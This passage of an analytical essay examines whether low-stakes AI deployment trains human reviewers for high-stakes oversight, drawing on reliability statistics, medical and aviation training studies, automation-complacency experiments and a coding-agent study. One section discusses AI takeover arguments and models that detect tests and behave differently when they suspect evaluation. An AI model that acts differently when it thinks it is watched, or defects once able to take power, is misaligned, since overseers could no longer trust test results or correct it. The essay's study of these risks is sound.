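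Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study the same problem in automatic safety monitors, which decide whether a vehicle may carry out its plan. They show that a log that counts failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use it cautiously. They also point out that if a monitor brakes and nothing happens, nobody knows whether it needed to brake. The same is true when a reviewer blocks an output, so someone has to judge the output independently to find out whether she was right.

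### The best formal case for staging

Bishop and colleagues give the best mathematical defence of starting small. They ask how much further use a clean record justifies, rather than trying to prove that a system is safe for its whole life. The further use then adds to the record. They call this approach "confidence bootstrapping".

Their method starts with how confident people are, before the system is used, that it has no dangerous faults. If it has none, it will never fail. If it has some, nobody knows how often they will show up, so the method uses the failure rate that makes the prediction most pessimistic. That is the rate for faults just rare enough to have stayed hidden so far, because very frequent faults would have shown up already and very rare ones are unlikely to show up soon.

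The next table gives the prior confidence people would need. For example, suppose the next period involves five times as much use as the clean record so far. To be 95% sure that this period will be free of mishaps, people must have been 92% confident from the start that the system had no dangerous faults.

| Planned use, as a multiple of past clean use | Prior confidence needed to be 95% sure | Prior confidence needed to be 99% sure |
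|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 0.04 | 7% | 53% |

The bottom rows give the strongest support for expanding in small steps. After 1,000 clean uses, people who began with only 50% confidence can still be 95% sure about the next 200. Big steps are riskier, as the top rows show, because anyone who plans a hundredfold expansion is relying almost entirely on what they believed before the trial, which may be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, a later paper by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly such assessments can fail.

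Growth also uses up the safe period faster than people may expect. Suppose one clean year justifies five times as much further use. A fleet of constant size can then run for five more years, but if the maker has been adding vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet will reach that limit in about a year and a half. AI software can spread much faster than vehicles. An office with a clean record of 10,000 outputs in a year would have grounds for 50,000 more, but might get through them in a month if it extended the system to the whole company.

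The method has strict conditions. The system and the way people use it must stay the same, or someone must show convincingly that the changes have not made the system less safe. Future cases must come from the same mix as past ones. There must have been no mishaps, since a single one destroys the confidence the record had built. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions are realistic for a self-driving crane in a factory or a driverless metro train, but much less so for cars on public roads, where makers keep changing the software. Most AI models in offices are more like the cars, because their makers keep changing them too.

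This is a case for expanding use, which is different from raising the stakes. An organisation can make a low-stakes record more informative about high-stakes use by choosing carefully what to count as a mishap. If it counts only errors that did real harm, the record will nearly always look clean. It could instead count every error that got past the reviewers and would have been serious in the planned high-stakes use, even if it did no harm this time. A clean record on that measure is evidence about the later use if the cases are similar and the reviewers work in the same way.

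### High-stakes situations with no trial run

When a type of case has never come up, the record is compatible with any failure rate on such cases, including 100%. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity will face such a case when an AI system first becomes able to take power from people. People can learn from failures before that point, but a failure afterwards would leave nobody to learn from it. They compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where every rung brings a reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone.

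*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that the comparison makes sense only if there is a single threshold beyond which everything is lost, and that experience with AI so far does not suggest one. It also objects that the book discusses accidents with reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. The reply is weaker than it looks because all the experience with AI it appeals to comes from lower-stakes systems. Lawfare's response to the book is more cautious and treats what happens before the first superhuman AI as an open question that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle.

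A comment on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes a better reply from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thinks Yudkowsky tends to blur the claim that people must get alignment (making an AI system want what its developers intend) right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything useful about it from earlier experiments and failures. The second claim does not follow from the first, and Christiano expects to learn a lot from trial and error.

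How much we can learn from those early failures depends on whether an AI system would behave differently once it could take over. In the discussion under the *non-review*, one commenter objects that abstract arguments don't show that the lessons of earlier tests are especially likely to fail in this case. Another says that testing someone who can't take over is obviously very different from testing someone who can, because only the second has a reason to defect. Settling this dispute would require understanding why AI systems behave as they do, because there are no cases from which to draw statistics.

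The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to describe what that understanding would have to achieve. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he calls situations in which an AI system could succeed at going rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers must train and test the system on safe inputs, then get good behaviour on dangerous ones without a chance to correct mistakes. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he adds that a system's motives need to produce safe behaviour only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every imaginable one. Developers can therefore also reduce the risk by limiting the system's options.

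Most moves to higher stakes are not like this. If a hospital's AI system contributes to a patient's death, the hospital can still investigate and protect the next patient. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is a strong reason not to rely on staged deployment for AI that could take control, but a weak reason to avoid it in hospitals or benefit offices.

A milder version of the problem does affect ordinary testing. Since at least 2024, testers have reported that AI models sometimes suspect they are being tested, and a model may behave differently when it does. If a model passes 1,000 safety tests but suspected a test in 900 of them, only the other 100 are direct evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use is then about 3%, instead of 0.3%.

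Low-stakes use has an advantage here because it is real work rather than a test. But a model that can detect a test may also be able to detect low stakes, so its good behaviour with marketing emails may not carry over to a payment system.

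## Training experiments in medicine and aviation

We can't tell from a record of past performance whether practice made the reviewers better, because there is usually no similar group that practised differently to compare them with. Experiments in medicine and aviation include such a group. Nearly all of them compare easy cases with hard ones, or expected problems with unexpected ones, and mistakes harm nobody in either condition, so the results are about difficulty and predictability, not stakes. The exception is research on surgical simulators, in which researchers follow trainees from harmless practice to operations on patients.

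### Easy cases first or hard cases first

Laboratory studies have often found that learners do better when training starts with easy examples. Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, trace this finding from Pavlov's dogs through pigeons and rats to people learning to tell sounds or images apart. The usual explanation is that easy examples show a learner what to attend to. Someone who has to distinguish two nearly identical tones may not know whether to listen for pitch, length or loudness, but can easily hear that a very high tone and a very low tone differ in pitch.

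Other experiments found the opposite, apparently because of how the categories were structured. The order of the examples makes no difference when people can put the rule into words, but easy examples can mislead them when they have to combine several features in a way no simple rule captures. Spiering and Ashby had people sort striped patterns by the width and angle of the stripes together, and those who began with hard patterns learned faster and did better afterwards. Spiering and Ashby argue that the hard patterns forced people to give up simple rules, such as going by width alone, that would have failed them later.

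AI systems make errors of both kinds. An invoice total is wrong if it doesn't equal the sum of its lines, so a reviewer could start learning with any invoice. Whether a summary of a patient's history is misleading depends on several things, including what it leaves out and how certain it sounds. A reviewer whose first examples were all clumsily written may learn to look for clumsy writing, which won't help them catch a fluent summary that omits an allergy.

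Identifying skin cancer is more like the summary example than the invoice example, because harmless moles can look irregular and early melanomas can look regular. Roads and colleagues trained 62 university students to tell the two apart. Each student practised on the same 96 images four times and found out after every answer whether it was right. Half the students went from easy images to hard ones, and the other half went from hard to easy. Both groups improved by about the same amount on a test of 48 new images.

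Two smaller differences favoured starting with easy images. Halfway through, both groups practised on the same medium-difficulty images, and the group that had started with easy ones did clearly better. Two weeks later, that group had also forgotten less about easy and medium images, though not about hard ones. Roads and colleagues conclude that the experiment gives no direct evidence for either order.

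Both groups in that experiment practised on hard images, but a low-stakes period may never include any. Roads and colleagues describe a study by Hornsby and Love that comes closer to this situation. People who trained only on typical mammograms did better on new easy and medium ones than people who trained on a random mixture, but neither training helped with hard mammograms.

A laboratory experiment on abstract patterns gives a less favourable result for easy practice. Garcia, Kuai and Kourtzi (2013), in *Differences in the Time Course of Learning for Hard Compared to Easy*, asked 16 people whether dots formed rays or rings. One group practised on obvious examples and the other on examples that were nearly alike, with 600 practice trials a day for three days. Both groups then improved on the same hard test, but the group with hard practice improved more. Another eight people continued with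 easy practice for six to eight days, and they levelled off after about the fifth day, still below the hard-practice group.

The easy group was nearly perfect on its practice examples from the first day, but it did worse than the other group on the test. A manager who saw only the practice scores would have thought these people were well prepared.

Practising only on hard cases can prepare people less well than practising on a random selection. For *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) recruited 142 novices for six experiments on hip X-rays. They expected practice on hard cases to work best, but found the reverse. In one experiment, novices practised on 200 X-rays chosen at random. In another, they practised on 62 that earlier novices had found difficult, each shown four times. On a test of 180 new X-rays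 chosen at random, the novices who had practised on difficult cases were less accurate by 0.85 standard deviations, a large difference.

That group also saw fewer different images, which may have contributed but is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a separate comparison in the same study, people learned as much from 320 images shown twice as from 640 shown once. Chen and colleagues think the difficult X-rays were unrepresentative of the ones on the test.

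This would also explain the dot-pattern results, where the test was hard and hard practice gave better results. In both experiments, practice worked better when it was more like the test. For an organisation planning a low-stakes period, whether to start with easy or hard cases therefore matters less than whether the period ever includes cases like those that come afterwards.

### How many practice cases should contain an error

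People who check AI outputs see mostly correct ones, much as emergency doctors see mostly normal X-rays. Medical teachers, however, usually fill their practice sets with abnormal images. Pusic and colleagues tested different mixes in a randomised trial with residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Residents who practised on mostly abnormal X-rays later caught more of the abnormal ones, but also wrongly flagged more of the normal ones, than residents who practised on mostly normal X-rays. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (Boutis, Cano and colleagues, 2016) gives the best mix from that work as 50% to 70% abnormal.

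Van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, repeated the comparison with 103 medical students who had no formal training in reading chest X-rays. Each student watched a video lecture and practised on 20 X-rays, seeing the right answer after each one. Twelve of the X-rays were the same for everyone. The other eight were all abnormal for some students and all normal for the rest. The students were then tested on 20 X-rays, 12 of them normal.

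| Practice set | Abnormal X-rays caught | Normal X-rays wrongly flagged | Abnormal X-rays given the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% abnormal | 97% | 44% | 53% |
| 30% abnormal | 89% | 30% | 51% |

The students who saw more abnormal X-rays mainly became more willing to call an X-ray abnormal. In signal detection terms, the two groups differed much more in their threshold than in their ability to tell abnormal X-rays from normal ones. Using the bell curves from the earlier example, I calculate from these averages that the two kinds of X-ray were about 2.0 standard deviations apart for the first group and 1.8 for the second. The groups were also about equally good at naming the disease.

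Changing eight practice X-rays was therefore enough to shift people's threshold for reporting disease, without anyone telling them how harmful a missed disease would be. Suppose both groups kept the same miss and false-alarm rates while checking 10,000 AI outputs, 200 of them wrong. The first group would miss about 6 errors and raise about 4,300 false alarms, while the second would miss about 21 and raise about 3,000. If 98% of outputs were correct during a low-stakes period, errors would be far rarer than disease was in the second group's practice X-rays, so reviewers' threshold could end up higher still.

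Managers would then have to reset that threshold before moving the same people to work where a missed error does more harm. Van Geel and colleagues recommend choosing the mix of practice cases with the later work in mind.

People who review AI outputs also need some practice with correct ones. Boutis and colleagues had 130 people, from medical students to radiologists, read children's ankle X-rays. The participants correctly classified 76% of the normal X-rays and 52% of the abnormal ones, but some normal X-rays, especially those of younger children, were among the hardest. A reviewer who has never seen unusual but correct AI outputs will probably stop too many of them.

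The participants were also poor at judging which kind of case they could handle. They called their answer "definite" in 30% of normal cases and 34% of abnormal ones, even though they were much less accurate on the abnormal ones. So a team's confidence after a low-stakes period is weak evidence of its skill.

Test scores can mislead in a similar way. *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes* compared conventional sets of test X-rays with sets that matched the everyday workload of a British hospital trust. Eighteen radiographers each read one conventional set and one realistic set. They caught 87.1% of the abnormal X-rays in the conventional sets but 78.5% in the realistic ones. An organisation that tests its reviewers on textbook AI errors should expect them to do worse in ordinary work.

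### Expected and unexpected emergencies

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they often know which one is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether this matters by giving 18 airline pilots three emergencies that regular training has to cover: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each one both in its familiar form and unexpectedly.

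The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had practised the responses many times, but had rarely needed to recognise an emergency or decide which response it called for.

A later simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology tested a remedy with 20 airline pilots. All practised handling engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar light aircraft, in 14 runs over about 30 minutes. The researchers told half the pilots in advance what would fail, and mostly repeated the same failure several times in a row. They told the other half only that something would go wrong, and varied the type of failure, the side, the timing and the wind.

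Both groups then flew with a combination of faults that neither had practised. The right engine began to lose most of its power during the take-off run, and later the rudder almost stopped working. To land safely, the pilots had to work out that if they slowed down too much with the good engine at high power, the uneven thrust would overpower the controls.

| Result in the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
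|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at the critical speed | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the final stage spent using uneven throttle to steady the aircraft | 46% | 18% |
| Own rating of how well they understood the problem, out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Average time to name the engine failure correctly | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |

Of the eight pilots with predictable practice who failed, four lost control in the air and four came down away from the runway. Three pilots with predictable practice responded to a loss of control by adding power, which made it worse. The effect is very large for half an hour of practice. The allocation was not fully random, because the researchers moved three pilots to balance the groups. However, those three were instructors or had extra experience in similar aircraft, and all of them went to the group that did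 worse.

The pilots with varied practice intervened better, but they didn't clearly notice failures sooner. Both groups took about the same time to name the engine failure. The pilots with varied practice seemed to name the rudder failure sooner, but only 12 of the 20 pilots named it correctly, and the difference could be due to chance.

Varied practice also didn't make pilots clearly better at handling surprises in general. In another test, the speed indicator gradually began to read too low, a fault unrelated to anything they had practised. The pilots with varied practice identified it after 118 seconds on average and the others after 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest general benefit. The pilots also took the tests on the same day they practised, so the experiment doesn't show how long the larger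 effect lasts.

These results fit the theory of identical elements, because the pilots in the varied group seem to have learned how uneven thrust affects an aircraft and applied that to a new problem that also involved it. A year of overseeing an AI system could resemble either kind of practice. Reviewers will learn to fix a particular mistake if the system keeps making it in the same sort of document, but they have a chance to learn why the system fails if its many different failures have related causes.

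Medical students sometimes benefit from a simpler kind of unpredictability, in which cases of different diseases are mixed together. *The Effects of Spacing in Radiology Instruction* (Rozenshtein, Pearson and colleagues, 2014) found that students taught this way scored 57.1% on image recognition, compared with 43.1% for students taught one disease at a time. However, *Online self-study of chest X-rays shows no difference between blocked and mixed* (Shah, Sibbald and colleagues) found no advantage to mixing, so this method does not reliably help by itself.

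Varied training can't cover every emergency either. In an FAA-funded review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that modern aircraft can get into too many states for checklists to include them all. Crews therefore need some ability to solve problems nobody has rehearsed. They expect surprises to become rarer and stranger as automation improves, which would leave crews fewer chances to develop that ability in ordinary flying.

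### From simulators to patients

Trainee surgeons, unlike the participants in the experiments described so far, have to use new skills where a mistake could hurt someone. Seymour and colleagues (2002), in *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, randomly assigned 16 surgical residents to standard training alone or standard training plus practice on a simulator. The simulator group practised until it matched a level set by experienced surgeons. Residents from both groups then dissected a real patient's gallbladder during keyhole surgery, with a senior surgeon present.

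The residents who had used the simulator worked 29% faster and made about a sixth as many errors. Those who hadn't were five times as likely to injure the gallbladder or burn nearby tissue. These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 residents, but a much larger body of research also finds that simulator training improves performance.

*Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies of simulator training in surgery and other medical work. Compared with no such training, it improved technical skill in test settings by about 1.1 standard deviations, what trainees did with real patients by about 0.8, and results for the patients themselves by 0.5. These figures suggest that part of the gain is lost between the simulator and the ward, but different studies measured different outcomes, so the figures don't follow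 one group of trainees. Two-thirds of the studies had no comparison group and only tested people before and after training.

Even allowing generously for weak studies, this is good evidence that people can learn from practice with nothing at stake. It supports starting with low-stakes AI more directly than anything else in this section. But the simulators reproduced the movements and decisions of the later procedure, and Seymour's residents had to reach a set standard before they operated. Low-stakes use of AI may not resemble the high-stakes work that closely, or require people to reach a standard before moving on. The surgeons were also learning to do a task themselves, whereas a supervisor has to notice when an AI is doing it badly.

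### Known answers and prompt feedback

In the image experiments, the researchers knew the right answer to every practice case, and in nearly all of the experiments they told the trainee soon after each attempt. Garcia and colleagues checked how much this feedback mattered by giving seven people repeated hard tests with no feedback or other practice. The seven did not improve significantly. But Chen and colleagues' novices, who had trained with feedback, kept learning during a later test without it. People may be able to build on a skill without feedback once feedback has helped them acquire it.

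With feedback, learning can carry over to new cases even when the task is difficult. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) trained 60 novices over four days. The novices chose which of two X-rays showed a tumour and pointed to it, and the computer then showed them the answer. They started no better than chance and improved at judging X-rays they had never seen. They gained little when they saw only the tumour, but did well when the image included some of the surrounding tissue. If the same holds for AI outputs, trainers should show reviewers errors within the whole document instead of in a list of sample mistakes.

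Progress can still be slow. *How much practice is enough* followed trainee pediatricians through 234 ankle X-rays. By the end, they had caught only 60% of the abnormal ones and were still learning.

Everyday use of AI gives people much less feedback than this. The students in the melanoma experiment saw a melanoma 192 times in one laboratory visit and learned the right answer each time. In the hypothetical team of twenty reviewers from the theory section, each reviewer would encounter about 50 errors a year and learn of about 30. A reviewer who approves a bad letter may hear about it weeks later if the customer complains, or may never hear about it.

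In *Learning from the machine*, eight radiology residents read 500 chest X-rays. After the first 150, half the residents read the next 200 with AI software that gave a second opinion, while the other half served as a comparison group. The software did not prove effective at teaching them. Eight residents are too few to settle the question, but the result is a reason to doubt that people will learn a skill just by working alongside a capable AI system.

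Low-stakes use does have an advantage over the pilots' usual training, because real errors come without warning. It also makes feedback easier to arrange. An emergency department can't hold back a scan for a day to teach the person reading it, but an office can ask a reviewer to commit to a judgement on a refund letter, hold the letter for a day while an expert checks it, and then tell her whether she was right, since a day's delay does the customer little harm.

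## Experiments on people who monitor automation

The trainees in the medical and aviation experiments had a problem to solve on almost every trial. People who supervise a working AI system mostly watch it get things right, and psychologists have studied how this affects them since at least the early 1990s. Most of their experiments keep the stakes low and vary how reliable the system is or how often errors appear, but a few vary the risk.

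### How people stop checking

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured the effects of complacency, or reduced checking, in 40 people using a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with the varying one.

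This happened only when people had other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. If an organisation gives its pilot project dedicated reviewers and later asks people to review a riskier system on top of their ordinary duties, the pilot's results will overstate how well the later reviewers will catch failures.

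*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found complacency in experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also thought that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. If they are right, a year of supervising low-stakes AI will not by itself overcome complacency.

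### When errors are rare

Reviewers can also miss errors because of the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools on screens cluttered with other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

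Fleck and Mitroff soon found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer, which meant that many of the misses had come from pressing the "nothing there" key too quickly. Wolfe's group replied that this option helps much less with harder images, such as those of airport baggage.

The prevalence effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The radiologists did worse in the clinic even though any scan there could have belonged to a real patient and nothing depended on the later session, so high stakes evidently do not cancel the prevalence effect.

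In signal detection terms, the prevalence effect is mostly a rise in the threshold for reporting a target. Reviewers' threshold could also rise if an AI system improves between the low-stakes and high-stakes stages, making errors rarer. The effect may be partly reversible. Wolfe and colleagues reduced misses by interrupting a search for rare targets with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers.

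### Meeting failures in training

Psychologists in Berlin tested whether people check a system more after seeing it fail. They used a simulated spacecraft whose air supply runs automatically until a part, such as a valve, breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and proposes a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges, which each stay visible for ten seconds.

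In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on this system and warned all of them that the aid could fail. The aid worked perfectly throughout training for half the students. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and misdiagnosed the last fault.

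| Failure of the aid | Caught out after a warning only | Caught out after missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Despite the warning, most students were unprepared for the first missed alarm. After that one real failure, they had learned almost as much as the others had from training. The percentages are rough because each group had only about ten students, but the results are good support for starting with low-stakes uses. People seem to need to be surprised by a failure once, and it is better if that happens where it does little harm.

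Students who had met missed alarms, however, became more careful only about that kind of failure. They watched the gauges more closely while the aid was silent, but they did not check its diagnoses any more thoroughly, and they accepted the wrong one as often as everyone else. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had earlier exposed people to wrong diagnoses in training instead. According to Bahner and colleagues, those people checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected both results. Staff who have caught an AI system leaving clauses out of contracts may look harder for missing clauses but still accept a clause that it has misread.

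A larger experiment tested how long the benefit lasts when the failures are of the same kind. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey recruited 88 engineering students, trained them for about four hours to diagnose faults by hand, and accepted only those who passed a test. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted this wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

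The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as trust returned. Over two hours, they looked at 97% of the gauges they needed, compared with 92% for students who had not experienced an early failure. The researchers had expected a longer run of correct diagnoses to make people more likely to accept the wrong one, but it did not.

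So training with failures can reduce automation bias even if, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, it can't prevent it. Some of the remaining bias has little to do with laziness. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every gauge they needed, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. An organisation that judges reviewers' thoroughness by which documents they open would miss this kind of error.

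These experiments varied the kind of failure people had already encountered, but not the stakes. The students also had better feedback than most AI reviewers get, because the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair.

### Raising the risk

Few researchers have varied the stakes. Some of them used cover stories about hazards on a route, or told people they would have to stay longer if they did badly. *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* (Hoesterey and Onnasch, 2021) uses virtual reality instead. People wearing a headset do a task near the ground or high above it, and they appear to fall if they make a serious mistake.

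In a follow-up experiment, 65 people repaired transmitters on an imaginary planet. Before each repair, they had to identify the type of atmosphere around them and coat a ramp to protect it from that atmosphere. If they chose the wrong coating, the ramp cracked under them, and they fell unless they got back in time. The ramp's height alternated every four repairs between half a metre and 70 metres above the ground, and half the people started at 70 metres. An automated aid gave some people a complete diagnosis and others only a hint that they had to follow up themselves. The aid was always right, but people knew only that it was very reliable and that they should verify its output.

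People with the complete diagnosis checked it less near the ground than at 70 metres. Their checking also declined during the experiment, much more so near the ground. They took an average of 39 seconds per repair near the ground and 43 seconds at 70 metres. They reported trusting the aid equally at both heights, so a survey of their trust would not have revealed the difference in checking.

Most of the carelessness that people developed near the ground did not persist when they moved up the tower, which suggests that complacency is not simply a habit. This is encouraging for staged deployment, but the evidence has gaps. The aid never made a mistake, so nobody knows whether the extra checking would have caught one. Even at 70 metres, people given the complete diagnosis checked less than people given only a hint. Participants' sense of danger also faded with time, especially at the top. And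 a 70-metre drop is hard to overlook, whereas an AI decision on someone's disability benefit may look much like a draft of a marketing email, and the person a mistake would harm is somewhere else.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) more closely followed the order of a staged deployment. Forty people used a driving simulator with an automated system that let them watch videos but required them to take over if it failed. They drove first in sunshine, then in heavy rain. During the rainy drive, the car swerved slightly four times, and half their pay supposedly depended on how well they drove. They trusted the system less on that drive, watched the road more and took control more often.

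Drivers therefore became more careful when the risk rose, right after a low-risk drive. But the swerves were also evidence that the system was less reliable, which would justify more monitoring at any level of risk. Since everyone took the low-risk drive first, the experiment can't show whether that drive helped them with the riskier one.

In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' attention to the road rose as soon as a failure started and fell as soon as it ended. The researchers had expected the extra attention to fade slowly.

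### Supervising a coding agent

The experiment closest to present-day AI oversight used an agent that writes and edits code by itself. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with the agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, visibly wrong on another and silently wrong on the third. Visibly wrong code failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed out the problem, while silently wrong code passed. The code had to pass this check before participants could move on, but they were told in the instructions that it covered only basic functions. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

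In one task, the agent had to add up what each member of a gym owed. Its silently wrong version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

In the first round, people fixed 27.8% of the silent failures (10 of 36). They then saw how their first three solutions had performed, and in the second round they fixed 51.4% (18 of 35). The improvement remained after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks.

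People recognised the error in 54% of these tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first. This improvement did not come from checking more often, since they did something beyond the automatic check in about 92% of the tasks in both rounds. Their checks also seemed better aimed, but that change was small enough to be due to chance.

Of the 71 silent failures, 43 remained in the code that people handed over. The researchers worked out how far each person had got.

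| What happened | Silent failures left unfixed |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but a different one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

More than half of these cases therefore involved activity that could pass for oversight but had little chance of finding the error. A manager who counted tests or messages to the agent would not have seen the problem. The last four cases show that noticing an error and stepping in are separate abilities.

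People nearly doubled their success between rounds, after only three tasks and one set of results. This is the most hopeful finding in this section for low-stakes practice, but it is less clear what they had learned. One participant, who had failed a task after feeling sure of all three, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Suspecting an experimenter of setting traps would not help much in ordinary work. People had also become more familiar with the software, and every group saw its results before the second round, so the study can't separate these explanations. In ordinary low-stakes use, moreover, reviewers don't get a list of their missed errors after three tasks.

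Programming skill predicted success better than experience with AI agents did. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent failures, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less. If using AI in everyday, mostly low-stakes work taught people to catch its errors, the experienced users should have had an advantage. The study could have missed a modest advantage because it had only 36 participants, six of them beginners, and participants reported their own programming skill and AI experience. Still, the results suggest that an organisation choosing supervisors for a high-stakes system should prefer someone who knows the work over someone who has used a lot of AI.

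People's confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had fixed the error. In 79% of the unfixed cases (34 of 43), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after they saw their first-round results. People did have some sense of how hard they had looked. The 16 people who fixed one silent failure but not the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. People also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 on the others, although some of that time may have gone into the repair. Comparing a reviewer's effort with her usual effort may therefore be more informative than asking whether she is sure.

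Visible failures seemed to make people more careful only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent failures (50%) that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. If the second figure is typical, a reviewer who has just caught an error could become less careful again after one good output.

This result may well not be typical. The 11 cases came from only six people, and one more success among them would have made the difference statistically insignificant. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 noticed that another program wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. The researchers, who call the result suggestive, still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty, but an adjustment based on about a dozen people per task is imprecise.

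It also conflicts with the spacecraft experiment, where students kept checking through 20 correct diagnoses after one early failure. That experiment was larger, so I would give it more weight on how long caution can last. But its students had learned which gauges to check for each fault, which made it easier to act on their caution. A programmer who has just seen an automatic check catch an error knows that the agent makes mistakes but has learned nothing about refunds. She may even trust the automatic check more. The two results are consistent if a failure teaches people to keep checking when it also shows them what to check.

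### Why low stakes discourage checking

Before the main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. The interviewees said they adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI system. One would not use an output directly if the task was important, but accepted low-stakes output more readily. Another checked the system's work at first, then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

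Some knew what they were doing, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others noticed only afterwards, for example when an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

Checking less is often sensible. If a thorough check takes five minutes and 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer spends more than four hours for each error she finds, even if she misses none. That is worthwhile if the error is a wrong dose, but not if it is a clumsy sentence in a newsletter. So people who are better at judging when to check closely will get less practice at it during a low-stakes period.

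The same problem affects the coding experiment. One participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if the tasks had been serious. The success rates may therefore understate what these people could do in a high-stakes job. The tower and driving experiments also suggest that people check more when they can see that the risk has risen. But many of the programmers did check and did not know what to look for, so effort alone would not have been enough. People who have spent a year glancing at low-stakes output may start high-stakes work willing to check carefully but without having learned how.

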